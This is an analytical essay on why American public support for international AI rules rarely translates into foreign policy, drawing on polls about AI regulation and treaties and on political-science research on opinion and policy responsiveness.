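# Why public support for international AI rules rarely shapes foreign policy

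## How public opinion could reach foreign policy

International AI rules are limits on artificial intelligence that states agree to follow. They can be binding, like a treaty, or voluntary, like a joint safety standard or a pause that several governments promise to observe. A few mild versions already exist, and researchers, campaigners and some people in the AI industry have asked for stronger ones. Agreeing to such rules is a foreign policy decision, and in a democracy one might expect the public to have some influence on it.

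In the United States that influence is hard to find. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, urged governments meeting in India to reject global governance of AI. In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

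Most Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI, and their government has ruled out one of the main ways of slowing it. These two facts don't quite contradict each other, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and want Washington to slow it without a treaty. The survey study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation, while Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This doesn't show that Americans want a treaty their government refuses. The international rules preferred in the other five countries would have little effect without the two leading AI powers.

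### Support, salience and the rest

A nurse in Ohio might tell a pollster that she favors a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems. Her answer would count toward support, the share of people who say they favor a policy when asked. In November, she might vote based on hospital staffing and grocery prices without thinking about the treaty. The issue would then have low salience for her, meaning that it matters little compared with other issues when she judges politicians.

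Her brother favors the same treaty and gives the same answer in the poll. But he also donates to a group that campaigns for the treaty, and he would stop supporting a senator he otherwise likes who voted against it. The two differ in intensity, which is how strongly a person holds a view, as shown by willingness to act or vote on it. The brother belongs to what political scientists call the issue public, the minority of citizens who follow one issue closely and may vote on it.

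Salience and intensity often go together, but a voter can have one without the other. Someone may refuse to use AI at work, argue about it at every family dinner and still choose candidates by their tax plans. Another voter may rank AI among the biggest issues of the day but be too torn to hold a firm view on what to do. Worry is different from both, and politicians have little to fear from a worried voter who thinks nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture self-driving trucks taking over his route and that there was nothing he could do to control it.

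The remaining two terms describe the relation between opinion and policy. Congruence is agreement between what the majority wants and what the government does, whatever the cause. Responsiveness is a change in policy that happens because opinion changed. Suppose the president signs the nurse's treaty because generals have warned that uncontrolled AI systems endanger military networks. If most people wanted the treaty, policy is congruent with opinion but not responsive to it, because the president would have signed anyway. Policy can also be responsive without being congruent. If support for a treaty rose from 20 to 40 percent, a government that had refused all talks might accept a voluntary standard to calm critics, even though the majority still did not want international rules.

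Congruence is much easier to measure than responsiveness, since it takes only a poll and a record of what the government did. To show responsiveness, a researcher has to work out what the government would have done if public opinion had not changed, and rule out that the government's own arguments changed public opinion.

### Five conditions

Political scientists have long described voters' influence on foreign policy as a chain of conditions. *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006), a review of the field, examined a short version: whether the public holds sensible views on foreign affairs, whether those views affect people's political behavior, and whether that behavior constrains policymakers. A longer version, with five conditions, makes it easier to see where voters' influence fails.

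1. People hold a stable preference. Someone who favors a treaty in spring should still favor it in autumn, and a small change in the wording of the question should not reverse the answer. Where answers swing, a leader has no clear demand to meet and can reasonably hope to talk voters round.

2. The preference matters to them. Enough supporters have to weigh AI against wages, health care and everything else on their minds, and some of them have to put it near the top. The nurse drops out here.

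3. They see a difference between the candidates and can vote on it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the president's opposition to AI regulation frustrated her, and also that she did not expect the Democrats to do better. A voter in that position has a view and cares about it, but has nobody to vote for on account of it. The same goes for a voter whose state is safe for one party, or who wants to punish a leader who will not run again.

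4. Leaders notice and expect a penalty. What counts is the leader's forecast of how voters will react, which may be wrong in either direction. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, recalls Henry Kissinger's advice to President Nixon to put off ending the Vietnam War, so that any bad results would come "too late to affect the [1972] election". No voter had yet punished anyone for those results. The advice rested on a guess about what voters would do, and it concerned the timing of the withdrawal.

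5. The penalty outweighs the other pressures on them. A president may know that a policy costs votes and keep it, because donors, allies, security advisers or the president's own convictions pull harder the other way. Asked in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, Donald Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, as Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported. A leader who sees the matter like that will pay a fair price in votes before giving way.

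All five steps have to hold, so a failure at any one breaks the link. In an invented example, 65 of 100 voters favor a treaty and 35 oppose it. Only 8 of the 65 care enough to let the treaty decide their vote, and 5 of those 8 either see no difference between the candidates or already back the one who favors the treaty. That leaves 3 who would change sides, while 2 of the 35 opponents would change sides in the opposite direction. The treaty's 30-point lead in the poll therefore gives the candidate who favors it a net gain of one vote in a hundred, which could change the result only in a very close race.

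If support rose from 65 to 75 and all the other rates stayed the same, the net gain would be about two votes. If support stayed at 65 but twice as many supporters cared, the net gain would be four. A campaign can therefore do better by making existing supporters care more than by winning over new ones, and a politician learns rather little from a poll that reports only support.

The conditions describe how public opinion can influence policy through elections, but policy can also match opinion for other reasons. For example, a government may adopt a popular policy because experts or allies pressed for it, without any threat from voters. Conditions two and three have to hold on election day, so a cautious leader may worry today about an issue that voters are ignoring if an accident or scandal could draw their attention to it before they vote.

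### Who decides, and what a treaty requires

In most democracies the executive conducts foreign policy and the legislature can check it. A prime minister usually has a majority in parliament and can expect its backing. An American president may face a hostile Congress, but has wide freedom to open negotiations or refuse them. Congress controls spending and foreign commerce and can declare war. It can press a president to negotiate, but it cannot practically conduct the talks itself. American voters have no national referendum, so they act on foreign policy only through the people they elect.

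Recent AI diplomacy clearly shows the president's role in foreign policy. Under Joe Biden, the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on the risks of AI, led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and took part in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The second Trump administration appears to have dropped this approach, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. When the United States rejected global governance of AI before a UN committee in 2025, its statement cited "the President's clearly stated policy" as the reason.

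The Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the advice and consent of the Senate, which requires the approval of two thirds of the senators present. The administration first negotiates a text with other governments and signs it. The president then sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee decides whether to hold hearings and whether to pass it on. The full Senate votes on a resolution of consent, to which it can attach conditions. If the resolution passes, the president may ratify the treaty or decline to. Many treaties also need an ordinary law, passed by both houses of Congress, before they take full effect inside the country.

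With all 100 senators present, approving a treaty takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the 66 needed with 99 senators voting. The Senate also has no deadline for voting on a treaty. President Clinton sent it the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

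Presidents can make international agreements without a treaty vote in the Senate. They can make some on their own authority, and for others they can ask both houses for approval by ordinary law, as happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement. A voluntary declaration, such as the one at Bletchley, needs no vote in Congress. But a successor can usually drop a voluntary commitment or an agreement made on presidential authority alone just as easily. Even a treaty offers only partial protection, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. One favorable election might therefore not be enough to secure a lasting agreement on AI.

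### Blocking and initiating

The public can block something a leader wants to do, or make the leader start something the leader does not want to do. The five conditions apply to both, but they are much easier to meet when the public is trying to block something.

In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support in principle military action against the Syrian government. The Commons refused by 285 votes to 272, and Cameron accepted the result. The public was wary of another war in the Middle East, and members of parliament knew it. Opponents had to win only one vote, and they could do so without a Syria policy of their own or a shared reason for voting no.

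A public that wants an AI treaty is in nearly the opposite position. It has to get a leader to act, and the leader can refuse by doing nothing. Critics have a specific, dated decision to attack when a president sends troops abroad or signs a trade agreement, but very little to attack when a president never opens talks. The public would also have to keep up the pressure for years, through negotiation, signature and the Senate, and its demands would have to be fairly specific. "Slow AI down" does not settle which systems a treaty would cover or how inspectors would check compliance.

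This makes it easy for a leader to offer something small. Superville and Tang reported that Trump, in the same remarks about China, conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no specifics. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both called for action that weekend, but neither set out concrete steps for Congress. Voters who aren't following closely may well take such statements as progress. And if talks begin and then fail, a leader can blame the other side, which will sometimes be at fault.

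Opponents of a treaty have the easier job at every stage because they only have to block it. A president or a committee chair can do that alone, and so can a group of 34 senators.

The public's power to block policy and its power to initiate it are not entirely separate. Voters can block things that would speed up AI. When Superville and Tang wrote in September 2026, American communities were already trying to stop the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Enough local refusals might slow the industry somewhat, or persuade a president that AI had become a political burden, but they would not by themselves produce an agreement with China. Initiating policy is also easier when a leader is already considering it, because public support can provide political cover.

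Countries where people do prefer international rules face a different problem. German voters could meet all five conditions and fully persuade their own government, but it would still have to persuade Washington and Beijing, whose leaders German voters cannot remove.

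## What polls on AI rules show and how firm the support is

The first of the five conditions for voters' influence is that people hold a stable preference, and opinion polls are the main evidence on whether they do. News reports on AI polls often fail to distinguish four questions: whether governments should regulate AI at all, whether its development should slow down or stop, whether a country should join a particular treaty, and whether states should make AI rules together rather than separately.

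Americans' support weakens as poll questions move from AI regulation in general to international rules. Large majorities want regulation, and most want AI to slow down. A majority also supports a treaty, but the best evidence for that concerns one type of weapon. When Americans are asked to choose between international and national rules, they split almost evenly.

### Regulation in general

In December 2025, political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, who wrote *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had a survey firm ask 14,239 adults in seven countries whether they agreed that AI requires regulation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 5.3. The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, with the United States at 5.4. Left-right ideology made no clear difference.

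American polls that name specific rules have similar results. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Seventy-nine percent wanted a government test for any new AI program that would make decisions with large effects on people's lives, such as those in health care or banking. Support was slightly higher among Republicans (84 percent) than Democrats (81 percent).

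Winning a majority is harder when people have to choose between two policies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a series of such choices on June 10 and 11, 2026. Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models beat no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. The wording favored standards, because the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, a position few politicians argue for. In a more realistic choice, required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, although only half of voters aged 18 to 34 chose required review.

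People are less sure who should regulate AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier polls, found general support for regulation and international governance. But it found only low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and often limited trust in governments too.

### Slowing down or stopping

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, and 64 percent said AI is developing too fast. About a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", compared with 54 percent of Republicans. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes the poll more reliable than polls of people who sign up online.

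The question was about pace and mentioned no policy, so a parent who thinks chatbots reached schools too quickly gives the same answer as an engineer who wants a law against training larger models. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) came closer to policy. Its poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

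Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's that would last until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. A poll that asked only the first question would have been reported as showing that nearly two thirds of voters want to halt AI. The institute interprets the 63 percent mostly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated, which seems right.

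Support for banning local data centers also depended on the alternative. Fifty-seven percent preferred a ban when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38 percent did when the data centers' AI systems would be subject to safety and other requirements. Local opposition to data centers is real, but some of it may be a protest against the lack of rules.

A similar problem affects a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that has campaigned for a pause in AI development. A majority of Americans said that expert-level AI should either never be developed or be developed only after people had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. That majority includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who want a safety test, and they would disagree as soon as a company passed the test.

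People who want a slowdown also have no obvious party to turn to. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between innovation and control.

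### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The Maryland researchers have the best evidence on a specific treaty, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. Respondents read a briefing and then the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had reviewed. In 2025, 74 percent, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats, said the United States should work to create such a treaty, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it.

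Support for the treaty had been higher in March 2024, at 81 percent, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It then fell more than support for any of the five domestic proposals in the survey, none of which lost more than four points, but two surveys are too few to show a trend.

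Majorities of 60 to 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that the United States would restrict itself and give its enemies an advantage. The arguments in favor convinced 74 to 81 percent. Since 60 and 74 add up to 134, at least a third of respondents must have found arguments on both sides convincing. Many supporters of the treaty evidently saw a good case against it, and a president who made that case loudly might win some of them over. But people who still favor a ban after reading that enemies might ignore it have given a more considered answer than most polls collect.

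The proposal also committed the United States to very little, only to "working to create" a treaty, and it concerned the military use of AI that people like least. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analyzing satellite images to finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last of these had the lowest support in all nine countries. Support was highest for uses where the AI did not kill and a human stayed in charge.

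A treaty covering AI systems that suggest targets or fly drones to jam enemy communications would therefore probably be less popular than the one in the Maryland survey. A treaty on training powerful general-purpose models differs even more from the one in the survey, so the 74 percent figure is very weak evidence of how popular it would be.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, fear of AI can lead people to want more of it for their own side. The result is only a correlation, but campaigners who hope that alarm will produce demand for treaties have reason to worry about it.

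### International or national rules

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, make the most optimistic case that Americans are open to international oversight. They surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through the standing panel of the RAND Corporation, a research organization. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more than half of those who chose one of the actual options picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership.

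This evidence is weaker than it looks. A public-private partnership can be entirely American. The question was about who should run advanced AI, and someone who doesn't want an international body to run it may still want that body to set limits. The most common answer was "none of the above", and Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences about institutions. They also found that people who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

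The AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating safety standards with allies, which is about the mildest form of international rule. Fifty-five percent were in favor and 26 percent against, but of the fifteen measures the institute compared by party, this one had the lowest support among both Democrats and Republicans.

None of these questions made people weigh international rules directly against national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg did so with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI with three features:

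- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. Respondents saw two of them side by side, chose the one they preferred, and rated both from 1 to 7. They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. In total, respondents judged proposals 256,302 times.

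Suppose a woman in Leeds prefers a national safety rule developed by firms to an international innovation rule developed by governments. We can't tell from her choice which feature decided it. But a computer combined the features at random, so safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to be national, and as likely to come from firms. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the emphasis on safety must be the reason.

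People chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but international proposals only 2.9 points more often than national ones. Both figures somewhat understate these preferences, because in about 43 percent of pairs the two proposals shared the feature in question, so it could not affect the choice. When the proposals differed on that feature, people chose safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time and international over national about 53 percent of the time.

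Results also differ widely between countries, which the average does not show. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people chose proposals with the first feature than proposals with the second.

| Country | Safety over innovation | International over national |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 |
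| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | −4.0 |

The experiment had about 2,000 American respondents, who made nine choices each. That was enough to rule out an American preference of more than about two points for either national or international rules. In China and India, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

Lundgren and Tallberg compare the weaker support for international rules in the United States and China with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences also reflect their country's competitive position. People in a country that leads a technology may see less to gain from sharing control of it. Some caution about the Chinese answers is also warranted, because respondents in an authoritarian state may avoid answers that sound like criticism of the government.

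In the pooled results, the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This makes sense because one country's military AI is a direct threat to others. But even on warfare, Americans showed no significant preference, and Chinese respondents strongly favored national rules.

The preference also depended on how people viewed international cooperation in general. Respondents who thought their country should work with others on global problems, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, favored international AI rules. Those who disagreed showed almost no preference. Some of the support for international AI rules may therefore reflect older views about cooperation rather than opinions about AI.

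The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among well-off professionals with higher education than among respondents with none of those advantages. Politicians and senior officials mostly come from the more advantaged group, so the people they know may be less enthusiastic about safety than the public as a whole.

### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason to doubt all such poll results. In the late 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans several times over four years and repeated some questions. On certain issues, so many people changed sides, in both directions, that their answers looked almost random. Converse argued in 1964 that a small group held real opinions on these issues and that most of the others had none but answered because an interviewer asked. Later, when George Bishop and colleagues asked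 people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third offered an opinion.

John Zaller gave a more generous explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have many half-formed and conflicting thoughts about politics. They answer a pollster from whichever thoughts come to mind first, which can depend on the wording of the question or last night's news. Their answers are sincere, but might be different on another day.

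Zaller's account fits AI well. People have heard that AI may cure diseases, take their jobs, help China and escape human control, and few have had any reason to work out what this implies for a treaty. The Maryland respondents who found both sides convincing are the sort of people he described.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the preference for safety is firmer than the preference for international rules. The preference for safety did not change significantly across the three blocks of questions, while the preference for international rules was more than twice as strong in the last block as in the first. Answering the earlier questions strengthened it, perhaps just because people had spent ten minutes thinking about AI. People also chose the proposal in the first position 55.8 percent of the time, whatever it contained. This doesn't bias the results, because every feature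 appeared equally often in each position, but being listed first helped a proposal about twice as much as being international.

The ratings show how readily people agree with whatever a survey proposes. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint. The published estimates imply that the most popular design (a safety rule that governments develop internationally) would score about 4.8 out of 7, and the least popular (an innovation rule that firms develop nationally) about 4.5. A pollster who asked only about the least popular design would find mild approval and could report that the public backs industry self-regulation.

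The AI Policy Institute found the highest support for statements that people could simply agree with. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. It is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch when the question mentions no drawbacks. These figures probably reflect a real wish for control, but they are a poor guide to what people would accept in exchange for it.

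Inattentive respondents add some noise to the results. In one question, Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents to ignore its apparent subject and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Sixty-one percent did so overall, and 57 percent did in the United States. The test was demanding, and preferences were if anything slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably didn't create the results.

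These surveys can't settle Converse's doubt because they report only one interview per person. The Maryland survey found 81 percent support for mandatory testing in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. Those totals could be close because people kept their views, or because many switched in both directions and canceled each other out. Only repeated interviews with the same people would show which happened.

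The worries people express about AI don't always match the international agreements they choose. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in six countries in the summer of 2024. The concerns people mentioned most often were weapons and lost jobs, but when they chose between international agreements, those that focused on user data did best. The researchers are not sure why. Perhaps people think governments can do something about data protection but doubt they can do much about weapons.

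### Sponsors and their questions

Many AI polls come from organizations with a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. That condition accounts for much of this result, since few people would expect any powerful technology to turn out well without them. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, described a poll for a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work AI threatens. The poll found that guardrails and copyright protection were among the most bipartisan issues in the country.

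Sponsors on the other side can do the same. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people whether they wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share in favor rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, which was still a minority.

A majority seems to support regulation however the question is worded, though the wording affects how large that majority is. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Its questions mentioned bioweapons and loss of human control, which probably raised support, but they also mentioned slower innovation. The Maryland survey presented arguments from both sides and found majorities of similar size. If sponsors' wording had created the support, the Maryland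 majorities should have been much smaller.

### If China stays out

A treaty that limits AI in both the United States and China is very different from one that limits it only in the United States, and most of the questions above could refer to either. The clearest test of whether this difference affects support would be an experiment in which everyone reads about the same treaty, but half are told that China has signed it and half that China has refused.

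The experiment by Gallego and colleagues comes fairly close to testing whether support depends on which countries join. Its hypothetical agreements varied at random in how many of the world's 195 countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who led the drafting, how strong the enforcement was and what the agreement covered. Broad participation was the strongest preference, and people in every country surveyed liked agreements led by the UN. But the proposals did not say which countries were missing. An American might worry far more about an agreement among 160 countries without China than about one among 40 with China, but the results can't show whether this is true.

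Experiments on climate treaties with students and adults in the United States and China offer a close comparison for AI rules. Learning that the other country would not sign lowered support on average in both countries, and learning that China supported the treaty raised support among American adults. The effect could well be larger for AI, where a country that holds back alone might lose military strength as well as money.

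Distrust would be a problem even if China signed an agreement. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, whose view of AI is some years old, 74 percent of Americans, including 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI development. Treaty inspections might reassure some of them, but the question did not include them.

Some evidence suggests that Americans would accept AI rules at home even if those rules had drawbacks. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 poll by the same firm, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and to slow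 China's AI development.

Voters can consistently want both safety and a lead in AI, and most choose safety when pollsters make them pick. But risking the lead in a hypothetical question is easier to accept than watching China take it, so support could fall quickly if that happened.

The share of Americans who care about leading in AI depends on how strongly they must feel to be counted. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent said it was somewhat important. Sargent and colleagues found that 72 percent rated American leadership at 6 or higher out of 10. A treaty supporter can therefore truthfully say that fewer than half of Americans care strongly about the race, and an opponent can truthfully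 say that about three quarters care.

Republicans and Democrats differ more on American leadership in AI than on regulation. Fifty-four percent of Republicans in the Pew Research Center survey called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Thirty-six percent of Americans said China was more advanced in AI, and only 12 percent said the United States was. People who believe China is ahead may not be persuaded by the argument that a treaty would let it catch up. They might see a treaty as a way to restrain China, or they might want the United States to race harder.

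### Which majorities a politician can count on

Majority support among Americans for regulating advanced AI is firm. It spans both parties and holds up against counterarguments, forced choices and changes of sponsor. A majority also seems to think AI is moving too fast, though the margin is smaller among Republicans, and this view doesn't show which policy people want. A majority supports stopping AI only when the alternative is to do nothing.

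A treaty banning autonomous weapons had clear public support in 2025. A politician who took this as support for a treaty on AI in general, or for one without China, would be guessing. The broader claim that the public wants international rules holds only in the countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied outside the United States and China, and by modest margins.

Estimates from the American sample suggest that a safety rule that government develops would win about 60 percent of its comparisons with other proposals, whether it was national or international. Because voters are indifferent between the two, an American president who wanted an international agreement on AI safety would have little reason to fear that they would reject it for being international. But the president could expect a national law to please just as many of them.

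## How often governments follow majority opinion

American policy matches majority opinion somewhat more than half the time, and when opinion changes, policy often changes in the same direction. But a government that ignored the polls would also agree with the public on many issues. The officials who make foreign policy also seem to pay more attention to business leaders and experts than to voters.

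AI policy is too new to have much of a record, so the evidence comes from older issues such as trade, defense spending and arms control. Researchers have compared thousands of poll questions on these issues with what the government did or what its officials wanted.

### The fear of a moody public

In the 1950s, several of the best-known American writers on foreign policy thought voters had too much influence on it. Page and Jacobs collect some of their complaints in *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*. The columnist Walter Lippmann called public opinion "a dangerous master of decisions when the stakes are life and death". The diplomat George Kennan blamed much of the country's trouble on presidents who felt they had to follow the public's erratic reactions. The political scientist Gabriel Almond argued in 1950 that most Americans had no settled views on foreign policy,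 only moods that swung between indifference and alarm.

*Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) tested this view of the public with polls going back to 1935. Pollsters had asked 1,128 policy questions at least twice in identical words. On 58 percent of them, opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points, about the smallest change the researchers could confidently distinguish from sampling error. Most of the changes they found were either slow and in one direction or fairly small, and only 13 percent were as large as 20 or 30 points.

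They also looked for the swings that Almond had described, meaning significant moves in opposite directions within two to four years. Pollsters had repeated 173 of the questions often enough to reveal such swings, but only 31 (18 percent) showed any.

This is compatible with the unstable individual answers that Philip Converse found. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 have real views on a treaty, 30 for it and 10 against, and the other 60 answer by tossing a coin. Every poll will find about 60 people in favor, even though about 30 people switch sides each time. The poll is still informative, because the majority matches the view of most people who have one. But only half of the 60 supporters have any commitment to the treaty, so a politician would be wise to discount the number.

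Random answers stop canceling out if everyone without a firm view hears the same message. Page and Shapiro give the example of SALT II, a proposed arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. When experts and newspaper editorials said it would help the Soviets gain an advantage in missiles, the public tended to turn against it. Page and Shapiro consider this a sensible reaction to new information, but they warn that American officials often control or distort information about foreign affairs, so the public can react sensibly and still be wrong.

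Almond's claim that public opinion on foreign policy shifts with moods is therefore a poor reason to ignore a majority, at least on questions that pollsters have repeated for years. Polls on AI treaties don't yet go back far enough to test whether opinion on them is stable.

### Agreement by doing nothing

The simplest way to study the public's influence is to take poll questions about proposed policy changes and check whether the government did what the majority wanted. The political scientist Alan Monroe did this for American national policy and found that the government's decision matched the majority's preference in 63 percent of cases from 1960 to 1979 and 55 percent from 1980 to 1993.

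A government that paid no attention to the public could come close to these figures. Suppose that majorities favor half of all proposed changes and oppose the other half, and that the government adopts 30 percent of proposals whatever the public thinks. It will adopt 30 percent of the changes most people want and, mostly by doing nothing, avoid 70 percent of the changes they oppose. Its decisions will therefore match majority opinion in half of all cases, only slightly below Monroe's 55 percent.

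Studies that start from polls probably exaggerate how much the public influences policy as a whole. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals in the news, where politicians have the most reason to worry about voters. Pollsters rarely ask about details such as a treaty's inspection annex, so these studies leave out many decisions that officials can make without worrying much about public opinion.

Barabas (2016) found that estimates of responsiveness differ depending on whether studies start with polls or start with the issues before Congress and then look for matching polls. Surveys often include no question about the options Congress is considering. On highly salient issues, Barabas found a negative relationship between public support and policy change. One possible reason is that Congress quickly settles popular proposals that nobody fights, so the ones that stay in the news are often those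 a powerful opponent is blocking.

### When opinion changes first

A stronger test is whether policy moves in the same direction after opinion changes, because a government that does nothing then gets no credit for agreeing with the public. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) applied this test to changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. But policy did not change in roughly a third of all cases, so the two moved together in fewer than half of all cases. The match was closest when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient, and slightly weaker in foreign than in domestic policy.

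Page and Shapiro concluded that public opinion was often a direct cause of policy, and that it affected policy more than policy affected opinion. The timing supports them, but a single event can also change both opinion and policy. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Americans became more willing to spend money on defense, and the defense budget grew. Voters may have pushed Congress to spend more, or both may have reacted to the invasion.

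Leaders can also change public opinion before they change policy. If a president spent a year making speeches for a treaty and support rose before the signing, the data would look as though the president had followed the public.

Research on government spending gives some reason to think that leaders don't usually talk voters into their policies. Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that public demand often works like a thermostat. When a government spends more on defense, people tend to become less keen on further increases. If leaders were generally persuading voters, support should rise along with the spending.

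O'Connell's *Dynamic Responsiveness in the American States, 1936 to 2014* summarizes research showing that state policy changed along with the public's policy views, and that these shifts may have mattered more than which party won power. Direct democracy did not consistently make states more responsive. Americans' lack of a national referendum on foreign policy may therefore matter less than one would expect, although the comparison is loose because states don't negotiate treaties.

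The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research in 2003 and found that public opinion affected policy about three quarters of the time that researchers tested for an effect. The effect generally remained when they accounted for interest groups and parties, and it was larger on issues that mattered more to the public. Burstein cautioned that researchers had studied too few kinds of issues to say how widely these results apply.

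Barabas found a negative relationship between an issue's salience and how closely policy follows public opinion, whereas Burstein's review would predict a strong positive one. Burstein's conclusion rests on more studies, and politicians plausibly take more care over decisions that voters are watching. His conclusion suggests that the average across all issues overstates how closely governments would follow majority opinion on an AI treaty, unless the treaty becomes prominent.

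### Officials and the public on foreign policy

Foreign policy is one of the few areas where researchers can compare the views of voters with those of the people who make decisions. In eight pairs of surveys between 1974 and 2002, the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations asked the public many of the same questions it asked officials in Congress and the administration. Page and Jacobs compared the answers to 1,153 of these questions for *The Foreign Policy Disconnect*, a book by Page and Marshall Bouton.

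Officials and the public differed by at least 10 percentage points on 73 percent of the questions. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because each survey reached only about 78 officials, few enough for chance alone to sometimes produce a 10-point gap. Chance is much less likely to explain gaps of 20 points or more, which appeared on about 42 percent of all the questions.

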